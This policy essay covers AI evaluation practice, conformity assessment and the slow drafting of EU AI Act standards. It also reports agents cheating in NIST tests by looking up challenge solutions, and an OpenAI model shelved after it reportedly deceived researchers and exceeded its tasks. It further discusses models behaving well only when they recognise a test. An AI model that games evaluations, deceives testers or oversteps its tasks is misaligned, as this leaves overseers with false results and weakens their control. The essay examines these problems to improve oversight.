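In the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is writing voluntary guidance on evaluation. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), covers setting the purpose of a test, choosing and running a benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI has also found agents cheating in its own tests, for instance by looking up solutions to hacking challenges online. An agent that cheats this way is scored as if it had succeeded, so evaluators have to read records of what it did to detect the cheating.

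A companion report from NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent, which is nearly always what buyers care about. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly every time. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%, but if the questions are a random sample of a larger set, its accuracy on that set is uncertain by about 5.5 percentage points either way.

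NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it gives to standards bodies to develop further. In July 2025 it published an outline of one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Starting from a zero draft could save these bodies time, but the draft has no authority until one of them adopts it.

### When the developer sets the bar

After testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Gangwar (2026), citing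 The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

The decision is good evidence that internal tests can matter. OpenAI gave up a product that it expected to be much better at working without human help, even though it had a commercial reason to accept the test results. A developer can also test a model earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else and can stop a release without waiting for a regulator.

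But "the bar" specifies neither a metric nor a threshold, so an outsider can't tell how often the model deceived people, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether an earlier model would have passed. When a developer releases a successor to a shelved model, the public also can't tell from such a statement whether the new model is safer or the developer has changed its standard.

Test results are harder to judge when a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved where testers could see it. A model with the same tendencies that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might have gone on sale. A developer that keeps revising a model until it passes a particular set of tests may also select for good behaviour in those tests rather than in general. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of the revision process and use them only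 for the final decision. They should also publish the limits before testing and report results for models that fail as well as those that pass.

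## Who checks conformity, and whether checking helps

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. OpenAI set its own requirements for GPT-6.1 Astra and judged the results itself. Providers of most high-risk AI systems in the EU will also assess their own products, but against requirements set by law. The value of an assessment to a buyer depends on what the assessor examined and whether it could report a failure without harming its own interests.

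### What a certificate covers

In 2010, French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had audited the company's quality system for more than a decade. The company hid the silicone before each visit, and the auditors focused on procedures and records. In a patient's lawsuit, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to examine the products or make unannounced visits, though they had to act on evidence of a fault.

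Buyers could misread a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 management standard for AI, in the same way. The auditor checks that an organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and acted on the problems it found. The organisation decides which part of its business the certificate covers. The standard sets no limit on errors. The provider of the job-application ranking tool could therefore keep its certificate even if the tool misread 30% of CVs with unusual layouts, as long as the provider had measured the problem and followed its own procedure for accepting it.

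| What the assessor examines | Document | What an employer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | The provider manages its AI work in an orderly way |
| The organisation, for EU law | EN 18286 | The provider has the procedures that Article 17 of the AI Act requires |
| The development process | ISO/IEC 5338 | The provider carried out each life-cycle process or justified leaving it out |
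| The product | A test against a stated limit | Version 3.2 reads 98% of employment dates correctly |

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, but it takes its objectives from the AI Act, whereas an organisation that follows 42001 largely sets its own. Article 17 requires procedures that keep each high-risk system in line with the Act, including ones for design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A provider with a 42001 certificate has done part of this work, but it may have no procedure for telling an authority that its tool has discriminated.

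ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It supplements 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a body accredited only under 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess technical systems. For outside assessments under the AI Act's own procedure, Europe's association of accreditation bodies prefers 17065, a standard for certifiers of products. An employer therefore shouldn't expect a 42001 auditor to assess the ranking tool itself.

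Two draft standards concern assessment schemes, which set out what the requirements are, who checks them and how often. ISO/IEC 42007 is a framework for people who design such schemes for AI systems. JTC 21 is writing a European conformity assessment framework, prEN 18285. According to AESIA (2025), a guide to conformity assessment, this work is expected to supply common terms and methods for certification. Until such schemes exist, two certificates for "trustworthy AI" could be based on completely different tests.

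### Three routes in one specification

ETSI's TS 104 008 offers three routes to a statement of conformity. All of them start from the same automated report on whether the system meets the provider's limits.

| Route | Who judges the report | Who states the result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider | The provider |
| Third-party assessment | An independent outside body | Usually that body |
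| Certification | An accredited certification body | That body, by issuing, refusing or withdrawing a certificate |

The outside assessor depends on the provider more than the table suggests. On every route, the provider leads the choice of metrics and runs the measuring software. The assessor verifies or accepts those choices "where applicable" and works from the evidence the provider supplies. If the provider's script skipped every CV that the ranking tool failed to open, the assessor would receive figures that looked complete and consistent but left out the tool's worst failures. She could find those failures by submitting CVs of her own, but the specification doesn't require her to. A certificate can even be based on a self-assessment report, though the certifier has to audit the report.

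ETSI requires auditors to be independent and objective, including in self-assessment, where the provider is the auditor. Clearly defined roles and objective measurements are meant to ensure this. They help, but an employee whose bonus depends on the launch date is not an independent auditor. A provider should at least assign the review to someone who doesn't report to the product's manager.

### Which high-risk systems may assess themselves

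The AI Act's version of self-assessment is called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses the technical documentation to check that the system meets the product requirements, and confirms that the design process and the monitoring after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. AESIA describes the marking as an indicator of conformity but not a test.

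The other route involves a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. It examines the quality management system and the documentation, can demand further evidence or tests, and in certain circumstances gets access to the training data and the model. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the notified body also monitors the quality management system afterwards, whereas internal control involves a single check.

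| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and justice | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems, if such standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
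| AI safety components of lifts and cableways | A notified body |
| AI in other regulated products, such as toys, machines and medical devices | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product law |

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, this works only if harmonised standards or Commission specifications also cover all the AI Act's product requirements. EN 18286 doesn't cover any of these, because it addresses Article 17, which is not a product requirement. A maker of smart toys with high-risk AI therefore has to wait for the other standards or pay for an outside assessment.

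The 2026 amendment fixed one weakness in the product routes. Under the original Act, an assessor of some products could examine the AI system without looking at the organisation behind it. Before the amendment was final, Jacobs and colleagues warned that under the Commission's proposal some assessors would instead examine only the organisation. The text the European Union adopted requires assessors to examine both, and adds surveillance of the quality management system.

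Hiring systems stayed under self-assessment. Lawmakers said they limited outside assessment because certifiers had experience of product safety but not of this kind of risk. That was fair in 2024, but it is a poor reason to make the arrangement permanent. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring systems, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors. It will need evidence of how well self-assessment works, which providers that assess themselves have little reason to produce.

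A provider is also the first to decide whether its system is high-risk. The Act exempts systems in the listed fields that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The Commission's draft guidelines make providers responsible for describing a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The ranking tool can't use the exemption because it profiles people, but a rival could sell something similar as a "CV formatting assistant". The rival would have to document its reasoning and register the system, so an authority could at least find the claim and challenge it.

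### When a new version needs a new assessment

ETSI distinguishes planned triggers for repeating measurements, such as a scheduled review or a system update, from reactive ones, such as significant data drift, falling performance or a security anomaly. Stakeholders reapprove the measurement method only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

The AI Act demands a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that may affect compliance, or any change to the intended purpose. The two sets of rules can give different answers for the ranking tool:

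| What happens | New measurements under TS 104 008? | New conformity assessment under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model every month, as it planned and documented at the start | Yes | No |
| The provider switches to another company's language model without having planned to | Yes | Yes, if the switch may affect compliance |
| The provider starts selling the tool for promotions as well | Yes | Yes |
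| The tool stays the same, but applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots | Yes, if the drift is significant | No |

The last row shows a gap in the Act's trigger, because a system can stop meeting the requirements without anyone modifying it. The provider's duty to monitor the tool after sale has to cover this case. The Commission is due to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

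The first row leaves a loophole, because a provider could write "we will retrain the model on new data" in its documentation and then treat almost any later version as foreseen. The US Food and Drug Administration, which faces the same problem with medical software, asks manufacturers who want advance approval for changes to describe each planned modification, how they will test it and what it could affect. The ranking tool's provider could state which data it will add and which limits on accuracy and bias every new version must meet before release. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that in June the EU's AI Office was developing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines should require this much detail.

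An employer that repurposes an ordinary chatbot for hiring becomes a provider and must carry out the assessment itself. Under the amended Act, the chatbot's original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, which it could do with one sentence in the terms of use. The employer could then have to assess a model it knows almost nothing about.

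### Annual and continuous audits

In a traditional audit, people interview staff, observe work and read documents over a few days, then write a report. Under TS 104 008, automated checks run all year. The Act doesn't require this, though ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require it.

The main argument for continuous auditing is that frequent checks reduce the number of people a fault affects. Suppose employers use the ranking tool for four vacancies a week, with 900 applicants each, and a fault appears at a random moment. With an annual audit, the fault would last an average of 26 weeks before the next check and affect 93,600 applications. With a weekly check, it would last an average of half a week and affect 1,800.

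Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If the software checks ten metrics every week, and each check has a 1% chance of reporting a false breach, the provider will get about five false alarms a year. These matter for what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which a certifier's systems could renew or revoke automatically. Revoking a certificate over one bad reading would be rash, so a person should confirm the breach first. Ignoring single readings would be worse, because it would lose most of the speed gained by checking often.

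Software also checks only what someone programmed it to check. An auditor who spends a day with recruiters might notice, without needing a metric, that they never open the explanations or that they share one password. Continuous measurement is therefore a good replacement for an annual auditor's spreadsheet, but not for the visit.

### Whether certified organisations do better

No study has measured whether AI standards improve AI systems, so the best evidence comes from older management standards. That evidence is hard to interpret mainly because of selection bias, since well-run companies are more likely to seek a certificate.

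Comparing certified with uncertified providers can mislead. Suppose 100 careful providers make errors in 2% of cases and 100 careless ones in 6%. Eighty of the careful providers and 20 of the careless ones get certified, and certification doesn't change anyone's error rate. The certified group then averages 2.8% errors and the uncertified group 5.2%. Certified providers could truthfully advertise that they make 46% fewer errors, but the whole difference comes from which providers got certified.

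Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used matching to reduce selection bias. In a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, they compared those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can account for differences that researchers observe, such as size and industry, but not for unobserved ones such as a manager's ambition.

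Even when certification benefits a company, the benefit may not come from better work. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) followed American factories over 11 years. The factories grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about their suppliers, which suggests that the certificate worked as an advertisement.

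The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more encouraging. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities subject to air pollution law. They found that certified facilities complied better with the law, even after adjusting for which facilities chose to join. The facilities already faced government inspectors and legal limits, so the result applies better to an AI standard that regulators enforce than to a purely voluntary one.

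Studies of certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, have often measured business performance rather than security. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) found no significant effect on companies' financial performance, while Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022) found gains in profitability and productivity. Neither result shows whether certified companies leak less data. It would be a similar mistake to judge ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, by certified providers' sales rather than by their systems' errors.

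### New York's bias audits

The closest precedent for the ranking tool is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must include selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is exempt. The published audits are also probably not typical. Rejected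 applicants could use the figures in court, so an employer whose audit shows a large disparity has a reason not to publish it.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

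Few employers visibly carried out bias audits under Local Law 144, so the law provides little evidence on whether audits reduce bias. It does provide evidence of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies and the regulator waits for complaints. The EU's registration duty improves on this arrangement, but only if someone reads the register.

### Pilots and sandboxes

Recent AI pilots have mainly tried out testing methods. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, 16 specialist testing firms examined generative AI applications at 17 organisations, including banks and hospitals. The organisers reported that testers had to work out what mattered in each application and often create their own test data. These findings are useful for designing a scheme, but the pilot couldn't show that testing made the applications safer, because the participants volunteered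 and there was no comparison group.

A regulatory sandbox lets a provider develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before sale. Spain ran an early one for the AI Act with 12 high-risk systems, and AESIA's guide is one of the results. The European Union's amendment requires every member state to have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. In the best-known result from an older scheme, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that British financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering the financial regulator's sandbox. This does not show whether their customers were any safer.

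It is too early to tell from this evidence what effect AI standards have. Organisations have been able to certify against 42001 only since its publication in December 2023, the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, and the duties for hiring systems start in December 2027. An authority therefore still has time to run the same 2,000 CVs through a sample of hiring tools before the duties begin, and again a year after. Comparing tools sold in the EU with those sold only elsewhere would help separate the effect of the law from general progress in AI. The study would cost very little compared with the assessments themselves.

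### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

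Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, and smoke is easier to measure than discrimination. Still, the experiment was randomised and the effect was large, which undermines the idea that professional standards alone keep auditors honest.

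Under the AI Act, providers normally choose and pay their notified body. For a few systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, the AI Office is responsible for outside assessments and the Commission appoints the notified body, but the provider still pays it directly. Because this rule excludes regulated products, it will apply mainly to biometric systems.

An auditor's independence is of little use without enough access to the system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries to a model miss problems they could find with access to its internal workings, training data and documentation. With query access alone, an auditor of the ranking tool could swap names on CVs and compare the scores, but couldn't check whether the provider had trained the tool on the same CVs it used for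 testing.

There may also be too few auditors. The European Commission's consultations before the 2026 amendment found delays in designating conformity assessment bodies. For 18 months, the amendment lets notified bodies for products such as machines assess AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Europe had a similar problem with medical devices. By October 2022, 17 months after stricter rules took effect, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then postponed the deadlines. Moving hiring systems to outside assessment now would probably create a similar backlog, which is a good reason to start with a random sample of providers.

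In the US, the largest developers are about to hire auditors, though no law requires them to. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story of 4 December 2026, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to set up an internal safety team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, to monitor the safety of their models. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

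The timing is awkward because the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check compliance with. Each company could also help write the standards and, like a factory in Gujarat before the experiment, choose and pay its own auditor. An external auditor could still be valuable, since outsiders currently see very little of how these companies test their models. The companies could make the arrangement far more credible by publishing what the auditor may examine, who can dismiss the auditor, and whether the auditor may report a failure to anyone outside the company.

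## How European AI standards gain legal force, and who writes them

Nearly all the standards for the AI Act are still drafts, so providers mostly can't yet tell whether their systems are robust or transparent enough to comply. To gain legal force, a draft must become a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law, and the Commission must then cite it in the Official Journal. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set the essential requirements and left private standards bodies to work out the technical details.

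### From request to citation

The normal path has six steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. It issued one for the AI Act in May 2023 and revised it in June 2025. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment.
2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies draft the text in JTC 21.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry, during which national bodies collect comments and vote.
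4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. The Commission reviews the finished standard.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

In a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work. They explain the law at meetings but do not draft the standards or vote. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope.

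In its final review, the Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should apply to the product rather than to a company's competence or resources. The Commission can't have applied the last criterion literally to EN 18286, which covers how a provider runs its organisation. The first criterion may be a bigger problem for the draft standard on risk management, which lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable.

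A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption is worth

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which, as the European Commission explains, shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If an authority doubts that the job-application ranking tool is robust enough, the provider would normally have to show that the tool meets Article 15. But if the provider has followed a cited robustness standard, the authority has to prove that the tool falls short. It could still do so, for example by testing the tool on CV layouts that the provider overlooked.

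According to the European Commission's 2025 request, the presumption applies only to the legal requirements covered by the cited standard, or by the part of it the provider follows. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to those requirements. EN 18286 therefore doesn't help a provider in a dispute about accuracy. The presumption also doesn't replace the conformity assessment or protect anyone from claims under other laws. Providers can comply without following the standards, but then they have to prove that they meet the requirements.

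By 21 October 2026, only EN 18286 had completed the process, and the European Parliament's research service described the other standards as under development. The table shows the latest known step for each standard.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
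| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German comment period ended on 11 November 2026; publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry from May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft; German edition dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2, 18281, 18284 and 18285 | Transparency, computer vision, data quality, conformity assessment | Drafts |
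| EN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy, robustness | Projects started in August 2026 |

JTC 21 is also writing a guide to how these documents fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative, so following it will not give a presumption of conformity.

The enquiry on EN 18286, the only finished standard, ended on 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*), and the Commission announced its citation almost nine months later. If the risk management standard takes as long after the German comment period ends, the Commission will cite it in August 2027, less than four months before the duties for hiring systems begin. Standards for accuracy and robustness will probably come even later. The provider of the ranking tool therefore has to start from the drafts and accept that some details will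 change.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's research service gives the revised deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides about JTC 21's work, gives August 2026. The committee missed both the original and revised deadlines for nearly all the requested standards. The slides attribute the delays to the novelty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The JRC had already noted in 2024 that participants often struggled to agree on which projects to start and what they should cover.

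In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed drafts that passed the enquiry to skip the formal vote. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that a new calendar also set strict time limits for dealing with comments.

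The main objection is that these measures take influence away from people who already had little. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. According to slides by CEN-CENELEC (2026), these organisations are only observers in technical committees but have the same rights as other experts in the working groups, which normally do the drafting. They can also comment during the enquiry and the formal vote. Under the October decision, the working groups receive the six drafts only for information and final comments, and without a formal vote the organisations lose their second round of comments. Comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next edition, which the Commission would have to review and cite again.

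CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted the four organisations before deciding, that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and that the measure is exceptional and temporary. This is a reasonable defence of the small drafting group, because large committees are bad at editing text, but a weaker one of postponing comments, because providers could rely on a faulty text for years. The measures haven't saved much time either, since only one standard has been cited and the last quarter of 2026 is nearly over.

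### Sixteen more months

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 then postponed companies' duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay after a public consultation, a survey of small firms and other enquiries into problems with the Act. It originally wanted the dates to depend on when standards became available, but the final law sets fixed dates.

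The case for delay is strongest for small providers. Without a standard, the ranking tool's provider would have to work out what an "appropriate level" of accuracy is, and might pay engineers and lawyers for a solution that the standard later contradicted. Large companies can afford to do the work twice. Authorities in different countries would also have to judge similar tools without a shared method.

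One argument against delaying the duties is that they come from the Act itself, and a provider can test for bias without a harmonised standard. At 3,600 applications a week, the ranking tool will process about 250,000 between the old start date and the new one. Equality and data protection law still cover those applicants, but the Act's requirements for testing, logging and oversight don't yet. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start date leaves more tools largely exempt.

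Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay for a different reason, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gave more time without fixing this. But lighter requirements would also have needed standards, and those would probably have been late too.

The standards were so late that some delay to the Act's duties was hard to avoid, and lawmakers were right to set fixed dates for those duties. Many of the experts who draft the standards work for companies that the Act regulates. If the duties had applied only once the standards were finished, these companies could have postponed them by prolonging disagreements in the committee.

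### Why ISO/IEC standards could not fill the gap

JTC 21 could have saved years by adopting international standards, and the Commission prefers to use them where they fit. CEN and CENELEC have already adopted several, including ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. Adoption makes a document a European Standard, but following it gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only if the Commission also cites the document for the Act.

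In its 2024 brief, the JRC compared what the Act needs with what the international documents contain:

| Area | What the AI Act needs | What the JRC found in ISO/IEC work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Control of the risks a product poses to people's health, safety and rights | Different aims and definitions of risk, often centred on the organisation |
| Data | Quality measures that suit the identified risks, with evidence that they work | Support for the organisation's broader objectives |
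| Transparency | Information that lets deployers understand and oversee a system | A taxonomy that could be a solid foundation if Europe added requirements |
| Robustness | General criteria for choosing and testing measures | Techniques for certain types of system |
| Cybersecurity | Protection that matches the risks of AI systems | Some usable controls in the ISO/IEC 27000 family |
| Recent technology | Requirements that also work for generative AI | Many modern systems not covered |

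The brief also asks for standards that cover a product's whole life cycle without containing so many abstract requirements that nobody can apply them.

ISO/IEC 42001 was the most tempting candidate because companies were already getting certified to it. The Commission assessed it against Article 17 and rejected it on the grounds that the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Companies that sell worldwide and want to meet both will have extra work, but citing 42001 would have given legal weight to a standard that lets a company set most of its own objectives.

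### Who writes the standards

Unlike measuring a toy's weight, deciding how much a hiring tool's results may differ between ethnic groups is a political matter as well as a technical one. *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (European Ombudsman, 2025) pointed out that standards bodies would have to make discretionary choices about fundamental rights. The Ombudsman opened the inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

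The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity driven by the market and by consensus. It said it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text complies with the law, though it accepts responsibility for checking that compliance. In the 2016 *James Elliott* ruling, on a case about defective building stone in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how such standards are made. The Commission's division between technical content and legal compliance works for building stone but less well for bias, because the choice of bias metric is part of the legal question.

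Corporate Europe Observatory also complained that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission has no official figures, but it cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It adds that drafting needs industry's technical knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the standards.

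Both claims could be true, because a headcount doesn't measure influence. Suppose 45 of 100 experts work for companies and spend ten hours a month on drafts, while the other 55 spend four. The company employees would then do two-thirds of the work. "Independent" could also include consultants whose clients are unknown to others. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who else took part or who those people work for.

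The four recognised organisations have some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC, the trade union body, leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental organisation, mostly follows the work. The EU gives the four about €4.2 million a year in total, of which ETUC receives only €366,000. That money has to cover all European standards, from toys to lifts. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and a lack of expertise still hold the organisations back.

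The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU lawmaking, wants better funding and simpler access for small firms, unions and civil society. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it also insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or collective bargaining. That limit is sensible, but a standard on how recruiters oversee a ranking tool will inevitably affect the recruiters' working conditions.

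### Paying to read the rules

The German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management starts at €173.40. Germany's standards institute lets registered users read drafts online during the enquiry, but finished standards are normally available only for purchase. Standards bodies defend their copyright because sales help fund them.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (5 March 2024), the Court of Justice ruled for two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the four. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. An applicant who wants to know what EN 18286 required of the ranking tool's provider should therefore be able to request the text.

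The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no such claim to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also says it must withhold this material because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. However, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter from April, notes that the Court took no position on minutes and lists of participants, so the Commission's reading is plausible but not settled.

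Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including public affiliations and minutes. The Commission objected that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so applying the same rule to JTC 21 would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against disclosing them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. Publishing names and employers should have very little effect on sales, since people don't buy standards to find out who wrote them. Publishing full minutes is harder to defend, since experts might then speak less openly.

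The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which she can't force it to act on. Her office announced the request two days after closing the case, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

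The Commission has proposed a new law to replace the 2012 regulation on European standards. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology, and says it includes new rules on transparency, inclusiveness and access to standards. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for most of the AI standards now being drafted.

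### Two other ways to write the rules

The AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards it requested are late or inadequate. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards and are free to read. A voluntary code of practice also covers general-purpose models, such as the language model inside a ranking tool.

| | Harmonised standards | Common specifications | General-purpose AI code |
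|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Experts in CEN and CENELEC | The Commission | Independent experts, after consulting companies and civil society |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes, once cited | Yes | No |
| Access | Normally for sale; the Commission discloses cited ones on request | Free | Free |
| State in late 2026 | One cited | None | Published in July 2025 |

Common specifications would partly answer the complaint about legitimacy, because officials accountable to elected politicians would make the value judgements. But the Commission would still need technical advice, much of it from the same companies, and it would lose the consensus that makes industry willing to use a standard. Common specifications are also less voluntary than standards, because a provider that ignores one has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

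In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. This is risky for accuracy and robustness, because JTC 21 has only just started work on them. The Commission could prepare short specifications for these two areas now and drop them if the standards arrive in time.

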